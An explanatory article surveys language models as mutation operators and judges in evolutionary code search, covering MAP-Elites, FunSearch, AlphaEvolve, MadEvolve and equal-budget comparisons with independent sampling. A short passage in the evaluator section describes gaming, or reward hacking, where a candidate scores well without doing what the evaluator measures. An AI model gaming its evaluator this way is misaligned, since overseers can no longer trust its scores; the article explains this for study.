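# Language models as mutation operators and novelty judges in evolutionary search

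## Evolutionary search and the two jobs given to language models

Evolutionary search methods use a computer to find good designs by repeated trial. The computer keeps a collection of candidates, such as programs, robot bodies or drug molecules. It makes changed copies of some of them, tests the copies, and uses the better ones as originals for the next round. For most of the field's history, the changes were random and the tests relied on a hand-written formula. Since 2022, researchers have given parts of both jobs, changing candidates and testing them, to language models. These are the systems behind chatbots, and they learn from enormous amounts of human text and code to predict how a text continues.

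### The loop

A toy example is the search for a program that takes three numbers, `a`, `b` and `c`, and returns the largest. The search may build programs from the three variables, from `max(x, y)`, which returns the larger of two numbers, and from an `if`, which chooses a result by comparing two numbers. The six tests cover every order of the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and a candidate's score is the number of tests it passes.

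The search starts with the program `a`, which returns the first number whatever the others are. The first number is the largest in two of the six tests, so this program scores 2. A *mutation operator*, a procedure that turns an existing candidate into a changed one, then replaces a random part of the program with something random. Often this doesn't improve the score. For example, `b` also scores 2. Eventually, the operator produces `max(a, b)`, which scores 4, and selection keeps it. A later mutation replaces the `a` inside with `max(a, c)`, and the result, `max(max(a, c), b)`, passes all six tests. *Crossover*, which makes a new candidate out of two or more existing ones, could have produced the same program by replacing the `a` in `max(a, b)` with the whole of `max(a, c)`.

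The whole loop is to pick a parent from the population, vary it, score the result, and decide whether to keep it. Each candidate the loop produces is a *proposal*. The literature usually calls the score "fitness" and the proposal "offspring", terms borrowed from biology. When the candidates are programs, the method is called *genetic programming*, and the toy mutation above is a standard one. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), for instance, uses it as the classical baseline, replacing a random node in the program's tree with a randomly generated subtree.

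### Why random edits held genetic programming back

The toy problem is easy because, unlike in ordinary software, every combination of its few building blocks runs and each step toward the answer raises the score.

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured how often random edits break real code, using 22 programs that ranged from short sorting routines to web servers. They copied, deleted or swapped whole statements or assembly instructions at random and reran each program's tests. On average, 36.8% of the edited versions still passed every test. For the four sorting programs, whose tests cover every line, about 27% passed.

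Schulte and colleagues present this as surprising robustness, and it is surprising given the common belief that one misplaced statement ruins a program. But a program can survive an edit without improving, and the surviving versions they examined by hand don't bring a search much closer to a program that does something new. They looked at 35 versions of a bubble sort, all of which still sorted correctly. Of these, 12 differed only in the spacing of the output, 10 changed internal variables to no effect, and most of the rest did redundant work or made redundant checks.

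A deeper problem is that useful changes to code tend to come in sets. Renaming a variable, for example, means changing it everywhere it appears. A random operator has to make all those changes at once or pass through broken versions that selection discards. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) put up to five bugs in a very small function and found that the chance of a random mutation fixing them all in one step fell exponentially with the number of bugs. With five bugs, 100,000 attempts produced no repair.

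Researchers coped by fixing in advance a small set of functions, variables and control structures, as the toy problem does. This keeps edits safe but limits what can evolve. *Going back to our roots*, a 2005 paper on biologically inspired computing, put the useful range of genetic programming at programs comparable to 50 to 250 lines of code. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) reviewed the literature and found nobody who had evolved non-trivial software from scratch. GenProg, which its makers revisit in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), did evolve patches that repaired bugs in existing C programs, but human programmers had already written nearly all of the code and the search had only a small repair to find.

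### When the score points the wrong way

Even with better edits, the score can steer a search away from a solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, and scored each network by how close the robot was to the goal at the end of the run. If the maze has a dead end near the goal, that score rewards driving into the dead end and staying there, since the way out leads through positions that score worse.

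Their alternative, *novelty search*, drops the goal and rewards candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones. The designer chooses a description of behaviour (here, the robot's final position) and a distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive*, a store of past candidates that were novel when they appeared. A high value means that x is in a region the search has rarely reached. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Search by closeness to the goal found it in 3 of 40, about as often as random selection, which found it in 4.

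Novelty search, however, selects candidates for novelty regardless of their quality. *Quality-diversity search* selects for both. *Quality Diversity* (2016) defines its aim as a collection of candidates that differ as much as possible, each as good as it can be for its kind.

### MAP-Elites on a grid of four cells

MAP-Elites, described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), is the simplest quality-diversity method. The user picks a score and one or more traits, for example a robot's speed as the score and its height and weight as the traits. The traits divide all possible candidates into cells. The algorithm places some random candidates in their cells, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, varies the candidate in it, and scores the result. It stores the new candidate in the cell matching its traits if that cell is empty or the new candidate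 scores higher than the one already there. Candidates compete only within a cell, so the algorithm can keep a tall robot even if a short one is faster.

*Coverage* is the share of the grid's cells that are filled. The *QD score* is the sum of the best score in each cell, with empty cells counting as zero.

Now put the toy problem on such a grid. The first trait is length: a program is short if it has at most five symbols, counting each variable, each `max` and each `if` as one. The second is whether the program uses an `if`. That makes four cells. One possible run goes like this:

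| Proposal | Cell | Tests passed | Outcome | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | short, no `if` | 2 | fills the cell | 2 |
| `max(a, b)` | short, no `if` | 4 | replaces `a` | 4 |
| `a if a > b else b` | short, with `if` | 4 | fills the cell | 8 |
| `a if a > b else max(b, c)` | long, with `if` | 5 | fills the cell | 13 |
| `a if a > b else c` | short, with `if` | 3 | discarded | 13 |
| `max(max(a, b), c)` | short, no `if` | 6 | replaces `max(a, b)` | 15 |

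The grid now holds scores of 6, 4 and 5 and one empty cell, for a QD score of 15 and a coverage of three quarters. A search for the single best program would have had little reason to keep the third proposal, which only ties with the second. The grid keeps it in its own cell, and one mutation turns it into the fourth proposal. Mouret and Clune count the use of programs in one cell as stepping stones to another among the method's main benefits. The grid also shows what each kind of program can achieve. For example, a short program with an `if` can pass at most four tests, because one comparison cannot determine which of three numbers is largest.

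The QD score reveals failures that coverage misses. *Quality Diversity* reports three MAP-Elites runs in a maze experiment with 1,024 cells and a maximum QD score of 1,024,000. All three runs filled every cell but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Many of their cells held robots that never left the maze's main trap.

### What hand-written measures of novelty reward

The only cell of the toy grid still empty is the one for long programs without an `if`. The proposal `max(max(a, b), max(b, c))` fills it, passes all six tests, and raises the QD score from 15 to 21. This is the largest single gain of the run, even though the program is just the previous winner with a redundant `b` added.

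This is the usual way in which a hand-written measure of difference disappoints. The search delivers exactly what the formula asks for, and what the formula asks for turns out to be cheap. Lehman and Stanley saw it happen when they removed two of the outer walls from their hard maze. A robot could now earn novelty by wandering off into the empty space outside in a slightly new direction, which takes no skill at steering through a maze, and novelty search solved the task in 5 of 100 runs. (Search by closeness to the goal solved it in 2, so going back to the old score was no remedy.)

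Describing behaviour differently doesn't necessarily help either. In the two harder mazes of *Quality Diversity*, searches that collected robots by the direction they faced over time made less progress than a plain search for the goal, because a robot can face many directions without moving through the maze. Final position worked much better because someone who already understood mazes had picked a trait that goes along with solving them. It's much less clear what the equivalent trait would be for stories, research ideas or open-ended games.

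*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that never stops learning slightly new ways to arrange silverware. Each arrangement is new and learnable but uninteresting to people. Zhang and colleagues see such cases as instances of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) requires that a system's products be learnable as well as novel. They must keep surprising an observer, and studying the earlier ones must help the observer predict the later ones. This rules out a television that keeps jumping to random channels, because the earlier pictures don't help predict the next one. Rearranged silverware might still qualify, depending on the observer. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that what counts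 as interesting under their definition depends on which features the observer chooses to learn about, so the definition leaves the hard part to the observer. For most purposes the observer that matters is a person, and a person cannot rate a million proposals during a search.

### The two jobs

Language models are used to address both weak points of evolutionary search, its random edits and its hand-written measure of what is worth keeping. Hughes and colleagues write that a model can both vary existing candidates and assess which results are novel and interesting enough to explore further.

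In the first job, the model is the mutation operator. It changes only the variation step of the loop. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) describes that step as drawing from a probability distribution q(x′ | r), where x′ is the new candidate and r is the content of the prompt, which includes the parent program and perhaps its score or a written remark on why it stalls. Changing r changes which candidates are likely. The model stays the same between calls, so anything the search has found has to go into the next prompt. The model's output may not be a valid program, so ordinary code has to check it first. In *Mutation Without Variation*, an invalid program goes back to the model with the reason it failed, for up to five retries.

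Lehman and colleagues hope that a model trained on enough recorded code changes can "approximate likely changes that humans would make". Public code repositories store millions of edits, many with a programmer's note explaining their purpose. A model that has learned from these edits should rename a variable everywhere it appears.

The second job is that of an *evaluator*, which decides whether a candidate is kept. An evaluator can be a *scorer*, ordinary code that runs a candidate and returns a number, like the six tests, or a *judge*, a model that rates a candidate for quality, novelty or interest. A scorer gives the same answer every time, but it is only as good as its tests. If the search could use constants, the program `3` would pass all six toy tests, since 3 is the largest number in every one. Scoring well without doing what the evaluator was meant to measure is called *gaming*, or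 reward hacking. A judge that reads the code might well mark down `3`, and the superfluous `b` too, but its rating is subjective and there may be no test to check it against.

Zhang and colleagues hope language models can do this job because they "already internalize human concepts of interestingness". They argue that models learn these concepts because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, and models are trained on that writing.

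Using a language model for either job relies on the human record in its training data, but the risks differ. When the model proposes a bad mutation, the search wastes only one evaluation if a sound scorer tests it. Misjudging what is interesting affects which candidates become parents, and later steps in the loop may not correct the mistake.

Studies of these two jobs differ in what they can establish. A demonstration shows that a search with a model inside it can reach some result, but seldom how much of the result is due to the search. Equal-budget experiments address this by comparing evolution with *independent sampling*, which asks the model for many fresh candidates from the task description alone and keeps the best. Running the mutation operator without selection shows which changes it tends to make. For judges, experiments inside a search show whether the ratings improve the search,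 while comparisons with ordinary people and with expert labels show whether the ratings match human ones. Controlled optimisation of a judge's score and case reports of searches that went wrong show what happens when a search optimises heavily for its evaluator's score.

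## Demonstrations: what searches with a language model as mutation operator have produced

The systems in this section call a language model thousands or millions of times. For each call, ordinary software builds a prompt, the model answers it, ordinary software checks and scores the answer, and an archive stores the answer if it is worth keeping.

### One mutation, step by step

Online bin packing is a small enough problem to show a whole mutation. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin before it sees the next. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible.

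Chacón Sartori and colleagues work through a mutation for this problem. Each candidate is a function that gives every open bin a priority, and the item goes into the bin with the highest one. The parent follows a rule known as *first fit*, which picks the earliest bin with enough room. In slightly simplified form, with `NEVER` standing for minus infinity:

```python
def priority(item, spaces):
    return [-position if space >= item else NEVER
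            for position, space in enumerate(spaces)]
```

The prompt contains this code and its score, which is 22 bins on a set of test cases that need at least 19. It also contains a note that first fit leaves usable space behind, and a request for one replacement function with the same name and inputs. The model replies with a new function:

```python
def priority(item, spaces):
    return [item - space if space >= item else NEVER
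            for space in spaces]
```

The new rule, *best fit*, puts each item into the bin where it leaves the least space. Suppose bins hold 10 and items of sizes 4, 7, 3 and 6 arrive in that order. Under both rules the 4 and the 7 go into separate bins, leaving gaps of 6 and 3. First fit then puts the 3 into the first bin, so the 6 needs a third bin. Best fit puts the 3 into the second bin and the 6 into the first, so it uses only two bins. On the test cases the new function uses 19 bins, so the search keeps it.

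Chacón Sartori and colleagues wrote this exchange in advance as an illustration, and both rules are standard, so it isn't evidence that a model can invent anything. But it shows the kind of coordinated edit that is hard to make with random operators. The new formula no longer needs a counter for the bin's position, and removing the counter takes two matching changes to the last line. Either change alone would crash the program.

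### Edits, rewrites and broken replies

A full rewrite is the simplest request for a function this short, but longer programs call for edits. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system that prompts the model for pairs of code blocks. The first block in each pair copies a passage of the parent program exactly, and the second contains its replacement. Ordinary software then makes the substitution. Edits leave most of a working program unchanged, while rewrites allow larger changes, so some searches use both. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) applies the method to cosmology, requesting edits about 70% of the time and rewrites about 30%.

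Some replies are unusable. Chacón Sartori and colleagues recommend running the quickest checks first, starting with whether the reply follows the requested format, then whether its content parses, and finally whether it obeys the rules of the problem. In another of their constructed examples, the model has to shorten a route through five cities and returns one that visits city 4 twice and leaves out city 3. The software sends the original prompt again with the faulty route and a description of these errors. The corrected route is valid and cuts the length from 9.24 to 8. A fixed limit on retries stops one bad reply from using up the budget.

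Repairing failed programs makes less sense when generating new ones takes little compute. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, discard any program that crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or returns an invalid result.

### Evolution through Large Models

Lehman and colleagues, whose 2022 paper was the first in this line of work, used a model with only 300 million parameters. They trained it on programmers' recorded edits, known as *diffs*. Given a file and the note attached to an edit, the model learned to predict the edit. To produce a mutation, the search gives the model the parent program and a note describing the kind of change to make. The main experiment used three such notes. The most common, chosen 40% of the time, read "Changed make_walker function". Of the other two, one was for a change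 of parameters and the other for a small change.

In the bug-repair test that conventional mutation failed, the function adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by 2. The first four bugs each misname a variable, and the fifth changes the 2 to a 3. The model could fix all five in one edit. Its success rate barely changed across the first four bugs and dropped only with the fifth, which suggests that the variety of bugs affects its performance more than their number. Larger models that could follow editing instructions did even better. The test is relatively easy, since four of the five bugs need the same kind of repair.

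The main experiment evolved walking robots in a two-dimensional simulator called Sodarace. A robot consists of point masses joined by springs, some of which expand and contract to make it move. Each candidate was a Python program that builds a robot, and its score was the distance the robot travelled over flat ground in a fixed time. The search used MAP-Elites with the robot's height, width and mass as traits. It divided each trait into 12 intervals, which gave 1,728 cells.

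Lehman and colleagues wrote four simple starting programs by hand, none of which produced a robot that walked well, and ran the search three times from each. Every run scored 1,024,000 proposals. Runs from nearly all the starting programs filled most of the grid. Those that started from a plain square were slower, because the search had to introduce loops or combine functions to connect the many squares needed for heavy robots.

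The model also proposed more useful changes when a program built the robot with ordinary-looking Python commands that add a joint or a muscle than when the program filled in a raw data structure. Both kinds of Sodarace program were new to the model, but the first looked more like the code it was trained on. Lehman and colleagues then trained the model further on edits that earlier runs had accepted. The retrained model filled more cells, reached a higher QD score and produced a larger share of edits that ran. A further round of training brought smaller gains.

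These results show that a small model can drive a long search in an unfamiliar domain. They are weaker evidence of how much the model adds there, because the main comparison is between the model before and after retraining. Only the bug-repair tests compared the model with conventional mutation.

### Training a second model on what the search found

The robots found by the search also served as examples for a model to learn from. A model that has never seen a Sodarace program can't write one on request, and it can't learn by trial and error if every attempt fails.

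Lehman and colleagues collected programs from nine runs of the retrained operator, including those that better programs had later replaced in their cells. They kept each program whose robot travelled at least half as far as the best robot any run had found for the same cell, which gave 280,000 examples. A stricter cut-off of 80% gave 95,000. Comparing robots only within the same cell preserved awkward designs, such as tall, thin, light robots that walk badly on flat ground but might do well elsewhere.

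They then trained code models of various sizes on these examples. A sample of 1,024 programs from a trained model covered about as many cells, with about as high a QD score, as an equal-sized sample of the examples. Models above 85 million parameters were not clearly better, and a model with no earlier training on code did worse.

In the last stage they gave the model a description of the terrain and trained it by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward, here the distance the robot travelled. The terrains included a tunnel, bumpy ground, and walls to the left or right that the robots couldn't climb, so no single design would work on all of them. Training was fragile and some runs failed, but the successful models produced a different robot for each terrain. In most cases these robots were comparable to or better than the best of 1,024 drawn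 from the examples or from the previous stage's model, though the improvement was often small. The search had started from a few hand-written programs and produced enough data to train a model that designs robots.

### Crossover by continuation

A diff model needs special training, but *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) showed how to vary candidates with any sufficiently capable language model and no instructions. The method lists a few parents in a prompt and lets the model continue the text. The next item in the list is the new candidate.

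For example, suppose the prompt consists of these three lines:

```
110100
110111
110010
```

Given three parents, each a line of six digits starting with 110, a model trained to predict how text continues will probably produce a fourth such line, keeping what the parents share and varying the rest. Classical crossover pastes a piece of one parent into the other whether or not it makes sense there, but the language model writes the whole candidate, so it can adjust the rest to fit.

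Meyerson and colleagues compare their method to *estimation of distribution algorithms*, an older family of algorithms that fit a probability distribution to good candidates and draw new ones from it. In their method, the language model forms something like that distribution from the few parents in its prompt, without retraining. They used the same procedure on binary strings, mathematical expressions, English sentences, prompts for an image generator, and Python code. They also report that larger models made better operators, as one would expect if the operator is just text prediction.

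The resemblance to estimation of distribution also suggests that a population that has lost its variety has trouble getting it back. If the parents are near copies of each other, the model's most likely continuation is another near copy.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes and colleagues built FunSearch, which applied this style of prompting to open problems in mathematics. Google DeepMind (2023) announced the system in December of that year.

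The best-known demonstration concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, with no three lists on a line. This means that no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the largest cap set has four members. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to n = 6, and exhaustive search becomes infeasible soon after that.

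FunSearch uses the model to evolve a function that assigns each list a priority, rather than to generate a cap set directly. A person writes the rest of the program, the *skeleton*, which stays fixed. The skeleton goes through the lists from highest priority to lowest, adding each one unless it would complete a line. Any priority function that runs therefore produces a cap set, and the function's score is the size of that set. The initial function returns zero for every list.

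Each prompt contains two parents from the archive. The software names the lower-scoring one `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one `priority_v1`, then adds the first line of a function called `priority_v2`, and the model writes the rest. This is crossover by continuation, and the ordering steers it toward improvement, because the third version of an improving function ought to be better than the second. Two parents worked better than one, and adding more helped little.

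The archive consists of separate populations, or *islands*, that evolve independently. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving one. Within an island, it groups programs that score identically on every input and picks group i, which has score sᵢ, with probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T) + …]

T is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. A group that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent at T = 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. T falls as the island fills up and then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between concentrating on its best programs and choosing parents more evenly. Within the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to become parents.

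Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google code model, without further training and drew about a million samples from it. For n = 8, the search found a cap set with 512 members, beating the previous record of 496. For n = 3 to 7, it matched the known records.

They also improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the *capacity* is the largest value that cₙ^(1/n) reaches or approaches as n varies. The best previous lower bound, from 2022, was 2.2180. FunSearch raised it to 2.2184 with a new construction. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to constructions with that symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The total improvement was the largest in 20 years, and most of it depended on a person reading the code. The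 lower bound is still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

FunSearch also searched for bin-packing heuristics, starting from best fit, the heuristic that the example above ended with. The table gives the number of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, as a percentage of that minimum. The OR sets are a public benchmark, and the Weibull sets have item sizes drawn from a distribution common in real scheduling problems.

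| Rule | OR1 (smallest) | OR4 (largest) | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

The evolved rules put an item in the tightest bin only when the fit is very close. Otherwise they tend to choose a bin that will still have useful room left, which avoids small gaps that will never be filled. The rule for the OR sets was trained only on problems of OR1's size, so its advantage on OR4 does not come from memorising cases.

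The comparison somewhat favors FunSearch, because first fit and best fit are general-purpose rules, while FunSearch tuned its rules to the kinds of items they would pack. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also note that earlier evolutionary searches had matched best fit, and that one that kept a memory of past items had beaten it. Those searches needed a person to define the building blocks for each problem, whereas FunSearch could start from ordinary Python.

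### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is the successor to FunSearch. It can evolve a file of several hundred lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolves a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It uses stronger models, a mixture of the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, and needs thousands of samples instead of the millions FunSearch used. Because it needs so few samples, it can spend up to about 100 hours of computing time scoring a single candidate. Its archive combines islands with an approach based on MAP-Elites.

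The prompts also contain much more information. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the candidate is a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt includes an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy, the current program with 86.2%, and an instruction to improve the current program. The model first proposes a larger network with a safeguard against overfitting, then writes the edits to implement it. Users can add equations or whole research papers to the prompt.

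The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. His method also works on 4 × 4 matrices if each is split into four 2 × 2 blocks. Using it once on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years nobody found a method that needed fewer, worked for ordinary numbers and could also be applied to blocks. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

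A numerical search program found those 48 multiplications; the language model did not write them directly. AlphaEvolve evolved this program from a standard one. Each multiplication method corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional array of numbers into simple pieces, one per multiplication, and the program searches for such splittings. The scorer ran each version of the program from several random starting points and recorded the fewest pieces it reached and how often it got there. Scoring the frequency as well rewards versions that succeed more often, even before any version breaks the record. Over 15 mutations the program gained features including random noise to help it escape dead ends and a penalty that pushed its numbers toward whole and half values. Rounding those numbers then gave a result that could be checked exactly.

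*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the method's need for complex numbers within weeks, and *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) analyses a family of 48-multiplication methods. The practical gain is modest. Applying a 48-multiplication method repeatedly to large n × n matrices gives a running time that grows as about n^2.79 instead of n^2.81, and theorists have long had methods whose running times grow more slowly than either.

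Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one, one more than the previous record. Many of the gains are similarly small. Soon afterwards, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reported that its open-source system matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

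Google has put several of the engineering results to use, which provides a different sort of evidence. One is a formula for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. Novikov and colleagues evolved it in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads not used in the search, and measured its effect across the fleet. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. Another evolved rule made an operation used in training Gemini models 23% faster on average, which shortened total training time by 1%. A third result, a simplified chip circuit, was correct but of limited use, because design tools used later in the process found the same simplification independently.

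### Cosmology in 2026

Outside groups now run such searches on their own problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the method to code that computes on encrypted data. MadEvolve, built by physicists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is more informative because it was run on the same problem from two starting points.

The problem is to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from how it is distributed now. The score is a correlation between the reconstruction and the truth in simulations, where 1 is a perfect match. Starting from the standard method, the search raised the score from 0.752 to 0.924, still below the 0.933 that the best human method had already achieved. Starting from that method, the search reached 0.959.

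So only the smaller improvement advanced the field. Li and colleagues also note that the first run never rediscovered the better human method, although it is well known and was presumably in the models' training data. They conclude that the system is better at refining and extending an algorithm than at recalling one. A percentage gain in a demonstration means little unless the reader knows how good the starting program was.

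In a second problem, recovering a radio signal from hydrogen behind much brighter foreground sources, the score rose from 0.743 to 0.971 over 342 generations. A version with 9 adjustable parameters had achieved nearly all of the gain by generation 52. Later versions had up to 60 parameters and improved the score by less than 0.4%. Li and colleagues describe the evolved algorithms as a patchwork of ideas, physically plausible but not elegant.

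MadEvolve also uses a conventional optimiser to tune the numbers in each new program before scoring it. Without this step, a search could reject a good idea because the model guessed a bad value for one constant. But the step also means that MadEvolve's results are partly due to the optimiser rather than the language model.

### Who gets the credit

A record like the 512-member cap set is unusually solid evidence that the loop found something new. Anyone can check that no three members lie on a line, and the model can't have copied the set from its training data because no such set was known before.

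It is much harder to tell which part of the loop produced these results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave the model a modest role, as a source of varied, working programs with "occasionally interesting ideas", and found that the exact choice of model made little difference. Novikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that AlphaEvolve performed better with stronger models. Perhaps stronger models could contribute more there because they could see scores and background material and edit a whole file.

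Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the 512-member set in eight dimensions, so a team with one-tenth of the computing time might well have reported no record there. Other results were far more reliable. Every run on the capacity bound beat the earlier best, and every run on bin packing beat the standard rules.

People contributed a good deal too, including the skeletons and scorers. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to pose them. Li and colleagues rank the wording of the prompt among the most important factors in their results. Detailed physical background and requests for radical ideas helped, while specific suggestions about what to change made the results worse. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards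 would lead it to valid solutions.

Novikov and colleagues tested some parts of the system separately, on matrix multiplication and on the touching-spheres problem. When they switched evolution off by giving the model the same initial program every time, it did worse on both problems than the full system with the same computing budget, averaged over three runs. Removing the background material from the prompt also worsened results on both. Using only a small model, or allowing changes to only one part of the program, worsened results on matrix multiplication.

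This is the best evidence in these demonstrations that evolution itself matters, but the comparison favors evolution. The variant without evolution had to work from a deliberately simple starting program, whereas a person with the same model and budget could ask for fresh solutions in whatever way worked best. Independent sampling of that kind would be harder to beat.

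## Equal-budget experiments: evolution against independent sampling

Independent sampling is a simple baseline for evolution. If the best of many independently sampled programs is as good as the best evolved program for the same budget, the archive and selection added nothing on that task.

*Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024), an early benchmark, compared four evolutionary methods on four problems with nine language models and concluded that evolutionary search helped. The 2026 experiments had more mixed results, partly because they used different definitions of an equal budget.

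### Two baselines at 20 dollars a problem

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested each method on nine of the mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on, with a budget of 20 dollars per problem. The evolutionary method was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. It got a fair chance because its lead author helped with the runs and the team tuned some of its settings after finding the defaults uncompetitive.

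The two baselines were independent sampling and *sequential conditioned sampling*. In the second, the model first writes 20 programs from the task description alone. For each program in the next generation, ordinary software randomly picks three programs that ran successfully in the previous generation and adds them and their scores to the prompt. The process starts over after ten generations. A program's score doesn't affect its chance of being picked, so this baseline has inheritance but almost no selection.

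All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little beyond the problem and the code that checks an answer. For ShinkaEvolve, 20 dollars paid for 500 to 800 proposals. The arrows show whether higher or lower is better. The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference, since AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
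|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
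| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions ↑ | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Every method reached the same value on two of the 9 problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling by 5 problems to 2 and lost to sequential sampling by 4 to 3. These are weak results for a far more complicated system, but they don't show that fresh samples are generally as good as evolved ones.

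Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because the full set of experiments cost more than 70 dollars per problem. A second run could easily change a few rows. On the touching-spheres problem, the small budget also left both methods far below the record of 593, so a win by 438 to 402 is little evidence of which method would reach it.

The pattern was similar outside mathematics. On ten optimisation problems from programming contests, where each method wrote 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, each with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six, and independent sampling beat it on two. The model's first programs for these competitions almost never ran, so both baselines needed an extra step in which the model fixed its own errors.

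### What the prompt gives away

The circle-packing task is to place 26 circles inside a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for this task contains expert hints, such as that the circles should vary in size, that a purely hexagonal pattern may fail at the edges, and that a particular optimisation library is useful. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with these hints and three times without. It reached its best known value in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three runs without them.

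Three runs is a very small sample, but the difference is large enough to make a comparison misleading. If one system has the hints and the other doesn't, readers will credit the search with knowledge that a person wrote into the prompt.

Giving every method the same hints doesn't fully solve this. The two baselines did worse with ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt: independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to prevent mistakes particular to ShinkaEvolve. When they instead supplied a function that computes the best radii exactly for given centres, independent sampling found ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 samples.

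### A wider search space for every method

The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. Earlier mathematicians built their candidate function from four fixed components, which left just three numbers to choose, and AlphaEvolve used the same setup. Every method in the table improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

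Gideoni and colleagues then kept the search methods the same and changed the problem's formulation. They allowed eight components and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the result by about 0.0039, roughly 20 times the improvement from searching the old one. For circle packing, they made the formulation more restrictive by capping each circle's radius at 0.1, and all three methods ended at 2.514.

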